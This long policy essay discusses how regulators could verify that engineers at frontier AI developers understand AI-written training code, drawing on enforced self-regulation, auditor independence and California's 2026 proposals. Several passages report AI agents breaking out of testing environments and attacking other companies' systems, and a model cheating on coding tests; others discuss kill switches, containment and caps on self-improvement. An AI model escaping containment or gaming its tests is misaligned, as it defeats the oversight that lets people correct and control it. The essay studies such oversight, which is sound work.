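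They meant tripartism mainly for enforcing existing rules. For writing new rules, they thought participation by a single group would be too narrow. This limitation is serious for targets on human understanding, because the most important argument would be over the definition itself. They expected that even with more groups involved, consumer representatives would have less influence than industry experts on technical committees. They thought it realistic to hope that such groups would become "credible watchdogs".

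Watchdogs also need a way to detect violations. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a code for supermarket checkouts that Australian retailers negotiated with a government agency and consumer groups. Shoppers who were charged the wrong price got the item free. They could largely enforce the code themselves because they could see the price on the shelf. But outsiders would not notice if an engineer could not explain a change to the training code, so a watchdog group would have to rely on audit records.

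Giving outsiders those records could make the audits worse. When the US Food and Drug Administration required drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality assurance units, the industry objected that the units would be less frank if officials and consumer groups could read their reports. The agency agreed not to request the units' findings in routine inspections. Comprehension audits depend on frankness even more, since engineers have to admit what they do not know. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested keeping internal reports confidential as long as the company follows its compliance group's advice, and reporting any refusal to the regulator and public-interest groups.

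For understanding targets, this compromise would hide cases that the public-interest group needs to see. If auditors gradually came to accept weak explanations, teams would pass, the developer would have no advice to refuse, and the group would never see a report. The group would also need a random sample of passed audits, with trade secrets and names removed, to judge whether the answers deserved a pass.

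### When regulators copy the first targets

An official who has to judge a developer's target will compare it with what other developers promise. If most require a named engineer to summarise each change, that will look like industry best practice, and a regulator that puts it in official guidance gives it the state's authority. Other definitions of understanding then become harder to defend. For example, a regulator might prefer to plant bugs and see whether engineers find them, but company lawyers could call that test experimental if no developer had used it.

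Courts might reinforce the common definition, though probably less under present law than Edelman's work suggests. Only a state attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when plaintiffs lacked clout. The risk is greater if people injured in an accident sue the developer. The developer could show the judge its published framework, its ISO certificate and a long record of passed audits, while the plaintiffs might have no evidence about what its engineers understood.

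A regulator could resist this by comparing developers' targets and raising the minimum. Suppose five developers promise that their staff will be able to explain 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of AI-led contributions. If the regulator requires everyone to reach the median, 60%, the average target rises from 60% to 66%. But the two most ambitious developers now have a reason to promise less, because high targets can raise the minimum. If they cut their targets to 60%, the average falls back to 60% and the median stays at 60%, so the minimum does not rise again. Developers that expected this rule might all have promised 40% from the start.

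The regulator could avoid the problem by basing the minimum on measured results instead of targets, since a developer has more reason to set a low target than to make its engineers fail. Outsiders would have to check the results. All the developers would also have to use the same measure, because a 60% pass rate in oral examinations cannot be compared with a 60% success rate at finding planted bugs.

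To prevent the first definition from staying in force just because nobody had challenged it, a law could make every target expire after two years unless the developer justified it again with evidence of how it had worked. This would be less effective if the old target stayed in force while officials considered the renewal, because the developer would have little reason to hurry and a busy agency might renew everything.

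Ayres and Braithwaite suggest a way to give expiry more force. The state could write default rules for any company without approved rules of its own, and make them strict enough that companies want to replace them. The state and public-interest groups could negotiate these defaults without the company. For example, a developer whose target had lapsed might have to stop using any AI-written training code that an employee had not explained to an outside examiner. The developer would have a strong reason to disclose evidence for a better rule. But the threat works only if developers believe the regulator would let the default take effect, even when it meant stopping an expensive training run.

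### Understanding that "prevails in the industry"

One clause in the comprehension audit is a good test of these worries. It does not require contributors to "exceed the level of understanding of deep learning that prevails in the industry" on a model's inner workings or the root causes of its behaviour.

Bodkin and colleagues defend the limit on grounds of feasibility. Regulators already test the knowledge of nuclear plant operators, but those operators work with systems whose principles are well understood. If auditors failed every team that could not explain what no one can explain, either all frontier research would stop or auditors would start accepting any plausible story. An independent researcher and two scholars from outside the industry wrote the clause, so it is not an example of a company lowering its own standard.

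But the clause lets the regulated companies determine how much their staff must know. Suppose university researchers find a reliable way to work out why a model cheats on its tests, and no developer adopts it. The industry's prevailing level of understanding would not change, so a team could pass without having heard of the method. A developer that invests heavily in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, gains no advantage in the audit over one that does not. And because much of what developers know is secret, an auditor embedded at one company may have to judge the industry's prevailing level of understanding from that company's staff alone.

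Some exemption is clearly necessary, but it need not depend on what the companies know. A law could excuse contributors from explaining behaviour that no published method can explain at reasonable cost. The standard would then rise as the science improved, whoever did the research, and outsiders could check it. Someone independent of the developers would have to keep a list of methods that were reliable and cheap enough to expect teams to use, and interpretability researchers would doubtless disagree about what belonged on it.

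The difference would matter if the team of thirty found that its newest model had started cheating on coding tests after the rewrite. The team could pass under the present clause by describing the rewrite and the cheating accurately and saying that nobody in the industry knows why models do this. The alternative would let the auditors fail the team if it had not tried the listed methods for tracing the cause.

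## The case for standards set by the state or by licensed outsiders

If people independent of the developers have to keep that list of methods, they could also decide how much a developer's staff must understand. They might be officials or work for private bodies that the state licenses.

The best argument for either arrangement is that competition discourages companies from spending on safety. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a Lawfare article, points out that a company which spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its computing power. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped a safety guarantee on new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

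Human understanding takes time too. Suppose two developers would each spend a month before every major training run making sure their engineers could explain the code, but only if the other did the same. If each writes its own target, both will probably leave that month out of it, although both would accept a law that required it of everyone. Heavier penalties would not help, because they would apply only when a developer missed the target it had written for itself.

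Competition may also explain why a developer would ask for stricter regulation. In August 2026 OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (reported in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). But a company can want more safeguards in general and still oppose a particular standard.

### California moves towards state standards

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety law. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken out of testing environments and attacked other companies' systems. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the agencies were to recommend how to require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the frameworks that developers write under SB 53. The order also called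 for an emergency "kill switch", which had been part of a tougher bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, went further than the September order, which had asked about checking rules that developers write for themselves. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". Independent testers would check companies during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing their models and shutting them down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

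The announcement warns that people could lose sight of how AI is developing, but its proposals do not include a required level of staff understanding, which would fit naturally in a baseline standard. For now these are only recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Newsom also asked Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum, which would leave states free to demand more.

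On 7 December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Bonta had sued OpenAI the month before, alleging that it lost control of experimental models that then broke into other companies' systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the bill's main provisions:

- Leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they spend on safety and how much on making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.
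- Developers could devote only a limited share of their computing power to recursive self-improvement.
- They would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.
- California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, without naming them, and that the cost of independent evaluation was still unsettled. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) adds that the office could restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or make developers use a set percentage of their computing power to reduce risk. In this account, the office could act only after certain findings, such as that AI was advancing too fast for developers to control, so it is unclear whether the limits would apply from the start.

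Senator Jerry McNerney introduced related bills. One would temporarily pause work on recursive self-improvement, and another would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. The second is probably the Assure Act, which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026).

KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers to Consider Legislation to Put Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which calls the Becker bill the Frontier AI Safety Act, quotes Becker as saying of AI that "we need to make sure" it is "interpretable". But the bill mainly limits computing power, which is much easier to measure than understanding. A cap would give engineers more time to study what AI agents have built, but would not require them to do so. The waiting period could do more if the law did not let it end until the responsible team had passed a comprehension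 audit. The state would then have a target for understanding, with a serious consequence for missing it.

Even a cap on computing power depends on how the state defines self-improvement. Suppose the cap is 15%, and a developer's AI agents use 25% of its computing power to design and test new models. If the developer classifies half of that work as ordinary engineering, it reports 12.5% and complies. The evaluators could object only if the state's definition were precise enough to prove the classification wrong.

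### How states already test understanding

American regulators have tested people's understanding of dangerous machines for decades. Nobody may operate the controls of a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission sets the requirements in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and examiners apply them using a manual called NUREG-1021.

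Candidates first take a written examination, which has 75 questions for operators and 100 for senior operators, who direct the others. The pass mark is 80%. The examination samples topics from a long catalogue of knowledge and abilities, so studying only a few is risky. Candidates then take an operating test, in which they perform tasks around the plant and answer questions about them, then deal with equipment failures in a simulator. They must show that they understand the actions as well as that they can perform them. After qualifying, operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

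A plant's owner may draft these examinations, but the Commission must approve the draft, and its own examiners conduct the operating test for new candidates. This is very close to Braithwaite's model, except that the owner drafts an examination instead of a rulebook.

In aviation, by contrast, the state decides what a pilot must know, and licensed outsiders do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration publishes the standards for each type of pilot certificate. A would-be private pilot must score at least 70% on a knowledge test, then answer an examiner's questions and fly with the examiner. Most examiners are private individuals whom the agency has authorised and the candidate pays.

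Reactors and aircraft are easier cases than AI research. Engineers know the physics, so an examiner can say which answer is right. The machines also change slowly, so a good question about a cooling pump will still be good next year, whereas AI agents might rewrite the training code that a question covers in a week. Thousands of candidates do similar jobs, so a regulator can reuse its questions and compare results. Past accidents have also shown which knowledge matters. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the signs of a leak and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident much worse. Nobody has a comparable record of accidents caused by engineers who did not understand AI-written code.

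The simulator method could still be useful if examiners planted faults in a copy of the training code. They would know the right answers even if nobody could explain everything else about the model. Keeping the copy and the faults up to date would be difficult, because it requires someone who knows the current code. A state that followed the nuclear example could have the developer prepare the exercises and an official approve them, without telling the team which exercise it would face.

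Another difference is that a reactor licence shows that a person is competent to do a job, while a comprehension audit shows that a team understands one piece of work. A developer's staff could all hold licences and still approve a change that none of them had studied. Licences would probably be more useful for the auditors, whose job stays much the same from one contribution to the next.

### Private regulators with a public licence

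The second version of this view keeps officials out of most of the technical work. Gillian Hadfield, who advised on California's recommendations and co-wrote the comprehension audit proposal, developed one such scheme with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments decide what results regulation must achieve and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, but could choose which. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that failed.

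For human understanding, the government might require that no more than 5% of AI-led contributions reach a training run without someone who can explain them. One private regulator might hold oral examinations, and another might plant faults. If the second method caught more problems at lower cost, developers would have a reason to switch. Officials would not have to choose a method in advance, an advantage that supporters also claim for self-set targets, but the government would set the limit instead of the developer.

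But developers could also switch to a regulator that finds fewer problems. The scheme therefore works only if the government can tell a cheap regulator from a lax one, even if their methods differ. The government could audit a random sample of each regulator's cases with a test of its own, but it would then need some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Revoking a licence would also be difficult in a small market. If only three companies could examine frontier developers, closing one might leave the other two without enough staff to take over its work.

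Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make participation voluntary. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that opted in. In return, those developers would receive protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

This gives developers a reason to accept an outside standard without being forced to. But a developer would leave, or never join, if meeting the standard cost more than the legal protection was worth. Suppose the protection saves a developer $30 million a year and the certifier's other requirements cost $20 million. The certifier could then add an understanding target costing at most $10 million. Ball's proposal also would not make a developer any more willing to have its engineers examined, because the protection covers customer misuse and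 not harm caused by a flaw those engineers missed in the model's training code.

California has begun to build a market of independent AI assessors. By mid-September 2026, Governor Newsom had signed bills on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on both.

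These laws specify who may check a developer in more detail than what the developer must achieve. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 813, written before the bill passed, describes a state commission that would develop and publish standards. If the commission wrote a standard for human understanding, and a later law made verification compulsory, California would have something like the aviation model. If the commission instead left that standard's content to each verification organisation, the result would be closer to Hadfield and Clark's market.

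The Lawfare article proposes a third arrangement, supervised self-regulation, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA regulates American brokerage firms and succeeded the dealers' association whose inspections impressed Braithwaite. The industry funds it, but the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and must approve most changes to its rules. This is enforced self-regulation in which the whole industry follows one set of rules.

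In the AI version, each member company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, whom the supervising agency would have to approve. The companies would lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules. Industry money would let the organisation pay market wages, which governments usually cannot. The same rules would bind every member, so no developer would fall behind the others by making its engineers study the code.

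The article concedes that the industry might capture such a body, but replies that every scheme faces this danger and that technology companies already influence policy through lobbying that outsiders cannot see. This is a good answer to someone defending the present system, but a weaker one to someone who wants a state agency with its own experts. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm can do it much harm by withdrawing cooperation. A body for five developers would depend on each of them for perhaps a fifth of its budget and much of its expertise. If each developer had a director on the board, it would take at least six independent directors to outvote them, and those six would have to understand rules that the companies' own researchers had helped to draft.

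### Auditors who depend on a few clients

Licensed auditors have a simpler conflict of interest when the company they examine chooses and pays them. An auditor with two developers as clients loses about half its income if one leaves. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire another auditor the next year.

The best-known failure of this kind involved Enron, an American energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, made lead audit partners rotate every five years and created a public board to inspect auditors. An AI law could copy all three measures. The ban on selling other services would matter most, because the few organisations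 able to examine frontier training code might also want to sell developers testing or advice.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment with a more thorough reform in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were usually higher. The researchers randomly selected some plants for a new system, which assigned each an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

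The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. It is still good evidence that the conflict is serious and that changing who hires the auditor can help. For comprehension audits, developers could pay a levy into a state fund, and an official could assign the auditors. Repeating an oral examination is harder, since the team will have learned from the first one. But a second auditor could grade a recording of the examination without seeing the first auditor's grade.

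Random assignment would work less well with five developers and a handful of qualified auditors than with hundreds of plants. Auditors who moved between companies would also need time to learn each developer's systems. If that took three months and they moved every two years, they would spend an eighth of their time learning. This seems acceptable, but developers would also have to trust auditors who had recently worked inside a competitor.

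Changing how auditors are paid does not remove the conflict of interest that arises when they may want jobs at the developers they audit. People who understand frontier AI policy move between the government, research groups and the companies. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, now works at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the move to the Office of Emergency Services gives the state expertise it needs. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. A law could make auditors wait before joining a company they have examined, though this would discourage some good candidates from becoming auditors.

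### Minimums that a developer must beat

A legislature can let developers draft the standard and still limit what they may write. In Braithwaite's coal-mine example, Congress tells the agency only which of the companies' drafts to reject. Braithwaite also suggested three alternatives to a performance target: a list of criteria, a level of harm that the law never tolerates, and a range of cost-effectiveness ratios. The right-hand column below adapts each of his ideas to human understanding.

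| Instruction to the agency | Braithwaite's example | A version for human understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Require better than the existing minimum | Approve only mine rules that give more safety than the 1977 statute | Approve only targets stricter than the results of a first year of audits |
| Refuse the state of the art | Do not accept existing mine safety standards as good enough | Do not accept a target because other developers use it |
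| Fix a result by a date | Halve deaths and injuries by a certain year | Halve the share of contributions that fail random audits by 2030 |
| List criteria that every rulebook must meet | Criteria for all companies' accounting rules | Include AI-led work, let auditors choose the sample and pause dependent releases after a failure |
| Define an intolerable level of harm | A level of ecological threat that is unacceptable in all circumstances | Never allow a training run that uses code nobody on the staff can explain |
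| Set a cost-effectiveness ratio | A range of acceptable ratios for proposed rules | Require any improvement that costs less than $50,000 per percentage point |

The first instruction needs a starting point. For mine safety, Congress could point to an existing statute, but no law sets a minimum for human understanding, so the state would have to measure a starting point itself. If a developer's teams failed 20% of audits in the first year, the agency could reject any later target that allowed a failure rate of 20% or more. A developer that expected this would have little reason to do well in the first year. The agency could reduce this problem by auditing work that the teams had accepted before the legislature announced the plan, although people would have forgotten some of that work.

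The legislature could tell the agency to refuse the state of the art without specifying a higher level of understanding, because each developer would have to propose one. If every current framework requires an engineer who can summarise a major change, a developer might offer one who can also predict what the changed code will do when a run fails. The agency would only have to decide whether that was better than what current frameworks require. Once other developers copied the improvement, it would become the new state of the art and the agency would have to ask for more. At some point further gains would cost too much, so the instruction needs a limit.

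The cost-effectiveness ratio could supply that limit. In the earlier example of three developers, raising the share of contributions explained from 40% to 60% cost between $15,000 and $45,000 per percentage point. Going from 60% to 80% cost developer A $35,000 per point, B $95,000 and C $155,000. An agency told to require every improvement that costs less than $50,000 per point would demand 80% from A and 60% from the other two. These targets gave the best average when the penalty was flat. But the agency would have to learn each developer's costs, and every developer would want to overstate them.

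Requiring a result by a set date gives developers the most freedom, but the state needs enough audits to tell whether they have succeeded. Suppose 20% of a developer's contributions fail at the start and the law requires that rate to fall to 10% by 2030. Auditors would need about 157 random audits in both the first and last years to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none occurred. At the pace Bodkin and colleagues estimated for their pilot, two pairs of auditors could complete that many in a year. A joint target for the five leading developers would need only about 32 audits at each in those years, but the state could not tell which developer had fallen behind, so penalties would be hard to attach.

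The agency could also set a stricter standard for new work than for existing work. Braithwaite noted that the US Environmental Protection Agency required stricter emission controls on new cars than on those already on the road. The people who wrote a developer's oldest training code may have left, and studying all of it at once would take a long time. The full standard could apply immediately to anything that AI agents write after the law takes effect, with a later deadline for the rest.

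A legislature could use the list of criteria sooner than the other instructions, because it requires no starting measurement and no knowledge of anyone's costs. A statute could require every developer to count AI-led work, let outsiders choose what to examine, and stop dependent releases after a failure. For the first two years, it could let each developer set its own pass rate.

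## Whether duties to write a safety plan change what firms do

A law that let developers set their own pass rates for two years would be worth having only if writing the rate down changed how their teams worked. Supporters of self-set targets expect that it would, at least when a penalty backs the document. Critics expect lawyers to maintain the document while engineers work as before. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show who is right about AI developers. But for decades other laws have required factories, mines, railways and caterers to plan for their own risks, and researchers have studied the effects.

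### Two planning laws and their results

In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturing plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Each plant decided how large the reduction would be and how to achieve it. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) analysed data on just over 31,000 plants across the United States over several years. Plants subject to these laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to take steps to create less toxic waste.

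This helps the case for self-set targets, because these states gave plants about as much freedom as SB 53 gives developers. But the states did not adopt their laws at random. A state that passed a planning law may also have been hiring more inspectors, and the data cannot fully separate the two effects. Plants also report their own releases to the federal inventory that Bennear used. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from changes in reporting rather than in actual releases.

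California has applied a similar duty to workplace safety since July 1991. Every employer must write and run an Injury and Illness Prevention Program that names a person in charge and includes procedures for finding and correcting hazards, investigating injuries and training staff. The employer decides what those procedures are. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out the first evaluation, *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), and published the final version in January 2012.

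The researchers first looked at deaths at work and found that California had not improved relative to other states after the rule took effect. They gave this little weight because many other things affect workplace death rates. They then compared inspected workplaces in manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care to see whether those that broke the rule had worse injury records beforehand, and whether injuries fell after an inspector cited them. The answers depended on what the employer had done wrong.

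| | No written programme | A specific duty not carried out, such as training |
|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors usually found it | Small, non-union workplaces on a first inspection | Larger workplaces, often after an accident |
| Injury record before the inspection | Better than at workplaces with no violation | Worse than at workplaces with no violation |
| Injuries after the citation | No effect | Down by at least 20% within two years |

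The 20% figure comes from the final version, as reported in Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*. The 2011 draft estimated a 44% fall after citations for poor training, which was the most consistent result for any single duty.

Workplaces without a written safety programme had, if anything, been slightly safer than those with one. Injuries fell only where an inspector found an employer neglecting a particular duty and, presumably, made it comply. This is a reason not to treat an AI developer's published framework as strong evidence of safety.

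Even that result is uncertain. Workplaces cited for specific failings had worse records to begin with, and a workplace that has had an unusually bad year often improves anyway. The researchers excluded the year of the inspection and controlled for other influences, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. A separate set of injury reports showed no effect, but many employers did not submit these reports and faced no penalty for failing to do so.

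John Mendeloff, who led the study, called the effects "real, but not very large" (Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012)). The statewide effect was also small, by a rough calculation. Inspectors cited violations of the specific duties in only 5% of inspections, or about 450 a year. The draft estimated that carrying out those duties prevented 0.29 injuries a year at a workplace with 30 employees. If every cited workplace were that size, each year's citations would prevent about 130 injuries annually, in a state with more than 700,000 workplaces.

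### Inspectors who stopped at the document

The small effect probably has a lot to do with how the state enforced the rule. Leaders of Cal-OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, told Mendeloff and colleagues that inspectors often asked only whether an employer had a written programme. Under the agency's manual, they were also supposed to find out whether workers knew who ran the programme, whether anyone had used it to report a hazard, and whether training had led to safer work. Such questions take time and judgement, and inspectors differed widely in how they handled them. Among inspectors with more than 30 inspections, those near the top of the range cited the rule about three times as often as those near the bottom.

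Employers also risked little by breaking the rule. The average penalty for a violation was $125, according to ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?* (2012). Cal-OSHA inspected between 8,000 and 10,000 workplaces a year, or roughly one in 80, so an employer facing the average risk of inspection could expect to lose less than $2 a year by not having a programme. The figure would be higher in dangerous industries, which the agency inspected more often. Two decades after the rule took effect, inspectors making a first visit were no less likely to find the written programme missing. Once they had cited an employer, however, they were much less likely to find another violation there.

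Two evaluations of voluntary schemes also found that signing up achieved little by itself. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that injury rates fell no faster at firms that joined a state programme for workplace safety committees than at firms that did not, although among those that joined, rates fell more at firms that complied well. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* reports only a weak and inconsistent link between enrolment and injuries, but reductions of up to 14% in one category of lost-time injuries at firms that completed their action plans. Firms that complete their plans may be better run in other ways, and some may have learned to classify injuries differently, so neither study proves that carrying out the plan reduced injuries.

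*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines why some firms carry out their plans and others do not, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

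The finding about threats is hard to interpret, because a firm that volunteers when nobody is threatening it may have meant to improve anyway. It still gives some support to Bodkin and colleagues' plan to begin comprehension audits with a voluntary pilot. The finding about surveillance is more useful to a legislature, which can decide how often inspectors visit but can't make a company sincere. Surveillance also matters for competition, because a developer that expects inspectors to check its rivals just as closely has less reason to fear that it alone will spend a month studying its code.

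Frontier AI developers would be far easier to inspect closely than California's workplaces, since a small team could visit a dozen developers every year. But California has not created such a team, and the audits in Illinois have not begun yet. Developers now have a legal duty to follow their plans, but without the regular inspections that seem to make such duties work.

What inspectors checked would matter as much as how often they came. If a framework promised that a named engineer could explain every major change to the training code, an auditor might find forty changes in the records, each signed by an engineer, and report full compliance. This is like asking a factory for its written programme. In a comprehension audit, the auditor also questions the engineer. A developer writing its own target could choose either method, and signatures take much less work.

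Mendeloff and colleagues suggested a third way for inspectors to work, similar to one the British safety regulator already used. The inspector looks for specific hazards, such as an unguarded machine, and then asks managers how their safety programme allowed them to arise. For the team of thirty, an auditor would start with a known fault, such as the rewritten training code ranking broken runs above working ones. The auditor would then ask which engineer was responsible for that component, what the engineer had checked, and why the developer's target had not exposed the gap. This would test the plan without requiring a general measure of understanding. However, it would only work if someone had already found the fault, and the people best placed to do so are the ones whose understanding is in doubt.

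### Managers who did not want the plan

Even a sincere head office can fail to change what its staff do. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied 13 mines belonging to two Australian companies. They held 151 interviews with mine managers and workers and 12 with senior headquarters staff, and examined injury statistics and internal audits.

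One of the companies, called Minerals Inc in the study, had strict safety standards for all its mines and audited every one of them. Its overall record had improved, and some of its mines had won industry awards. Yet on a ranking that combined injuries and audit results, the worst of the five mines studied performed twice as badly as the best. At the mines with poor records, workers assumed that new safety procedures existed to protect managers. They were reluctant to report incidents in case they might "get nailed for something". Middle managers, who saw production as their job, let overdue safety actions pile up.

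The company also depended on deputies, the lowest rank of underground manager. Deputies spent their shifts with the crew and had usually been crew members themselves. If they enforced a safety procedure, the crew might turn on them, and if they stopped work for safety, a supervisor might humiliate them for losing production. Many decided they were safest doing as little as possible with the system.

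At the second company, the problem was headquarters, which had left each mine to manage its own safety for years and adopted common standards reluctantly, partly because government regulations now required proper systems. "I quickly lose interest when reading through systems charts," one of its leaders admitted. At one mine, workers had to fill in a safety card before each shift and each new job, but many said that managers gave them no time to do so and got angry if they took it.

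The two companies helped choose the mines, and the sample was meant to include both leaders and laggards, so it does not show how common these problems are. Interviews also cannot establish that mistrust caused the poor results, since miners who see colleagues get hurt have good reason to stop trusting their managers. But the contrast between mines under the same corporate standards is hard to explain by the content of the standards.

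Railways offer a case that is legally closer to Braithwaite's proposal. Hutter (2001), in *Is enforced self-regulation a form of risk taking?*, examined how enforced self-regulation of health and safety worked at British Railways. How much people knew about the law varied with their position in the hierarchy. Hutter's work suggests that companies need the threat of legal sanctions to manage risks properly, but that sanctions alone are not enough. A case study of one national railway cannot show how many accidents the system prevented, or whether detailed government rules would have prevented more. It does suggest that a lawyer's knowledge of a developer's understanding target is poor evidence that the engineers know about it.

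It is hard to know whether frontier developers have the management commitment that these studies found important. They lack the mining industry's history of strikes and fatal disasters, and many of their researchers worry about AI risk. But they are under intense pressure to produce. Because AI agents produce so much code, a rule that someone must study each major change could easily become another safety card. Team leads would be in much the same position as the deputies, because they work beside the researchers whose understanding they would have to question, and they answer to people who want the next model released.

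The fear of getting "nailed" among miners in the mining study is also a reason to adopt Bodkin and colleagues' rule against disciplining engineers who do badly, rather than Braithwaite's emphasis on punishing violators. The rule would not remove all the pressure on engineers, because a failed audit would still delay a release and colleagues would know whose team failed.

A regulator cannot tell from a framework alone whether a firm is committed to it, but it could look for signs. An inspector might ask several team leads separately when someone last delayed a training run to study the code, and what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody could remember such a delay in a year of rapid AI-written changes, the target for human understanding would probably be having little effect.

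### Firms that could not plan

Some firms fail to plan because they do not know how. In *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, Yapp and Fairman (2006) studied about 80 small catering businesses in England and Wales. The law required owners to carry out a "hazard analysis" to find and control the steps critical to food safety. The researchers examined the local authority's records on each business, interviewed the owner and assessed the premises themselves, so they did not have to rely on what owners told them.

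About 42% of the owners did not understand what a hazard analysis was or what it required of them. Lack of time held back 54% of the businesses, especially with duties of this kind. Many owners did not think it was their job to find out what the law required, and waited for an inspector to tell them. A third had not noticed problems on their own premises until an inspector pointed them out, partly because they had grown used to them.

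These results do not show that small firms do better under detailed rules. Mistrust of the law or its inspectors led 83% of the businesses not to comply with at least one rule, and some of those rules were detailed. The owner of a pub with cracked floor tiles said, "I don't prepare food on the floor." The study also did not compare businesses under different types of law, and it measured compliance, not how many customers fell ill.

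Frontier developers are clearly large enough, since the companies with the heaviest duties under state law can afford lawyers, compliance staff and people to examine engineers. Extending understanding targets to small AI companies would raise the caterers' problem. California's legislature eased that problem for workplace safety in 1993 by reducing paperwork for small employers and providing model programmes for those in low-hazard industries. A template for understanding targets would save small companies work, but it would also give official backing to one early definition of understanding.

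Even a large developer may lack the competence to set good understanding targets. A large food manufacturer can hire someone who has done a hazard analysis before, but no developer can hire someone with years of experience in setting understanding targets, because nobody has any. A developer's first target might therefore be poor even if the company meant to write a good one. Its researchers may also, like the caterers, get used to what they see every day. People who approve AI-written code each morning may stop noticing how little of it they could explain, so even large companies have a reason to bring in outside examiners.

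### Nobody can yet count understanding from outside

The clearest evidence in favour of planning laws concerns pollution and injuries, which people outside the firm can measure. This means they can catch firms that cheat. An official can measure what comes out of a chimney, as the inspectors in the Gujarat experiment did. An injured worker may go to hospital or file an insurance claim, and Mendeloff and colleagues used deaths and insurance records partly because employers find these harder to hide.

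There is no such independent count of human understanding. If the team of thirty gradually loses track of its training code, the loss will not show up in emissions readings or hospital records. Outsiders will learn of it only if somebody examines the engineers or something goes wrong, and the developer may not know either. Outsiders could count frontier developers' serious safety incidents and the computing power they spend on training, but incidents are too rare to show whether understanding has improved from one year to the next, and computing power does not measure understanding.

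This makes a bad plan harder to correct. If a factory writes a useless pollution plan, both it and the regulator will still see high releases in its figures, but a developer that writes a useless understanding target may see only passing results. Like a bank that models its own risks, the developer can also choose a measure that makes it look good.

It would also be hard to tell whether the law was working. Bennear could compare plants in the 14 states with plants elsewhere, but there are few leading developers, and a law that applied to all of them at once would leave no similar companies to compare them with. A legislature could get around this by phasing the targets in, applying them in the first year only to randomly chosen teams at each developer. Examiners could then give every team the same kind of exercise, planting faults in a copy of its code.

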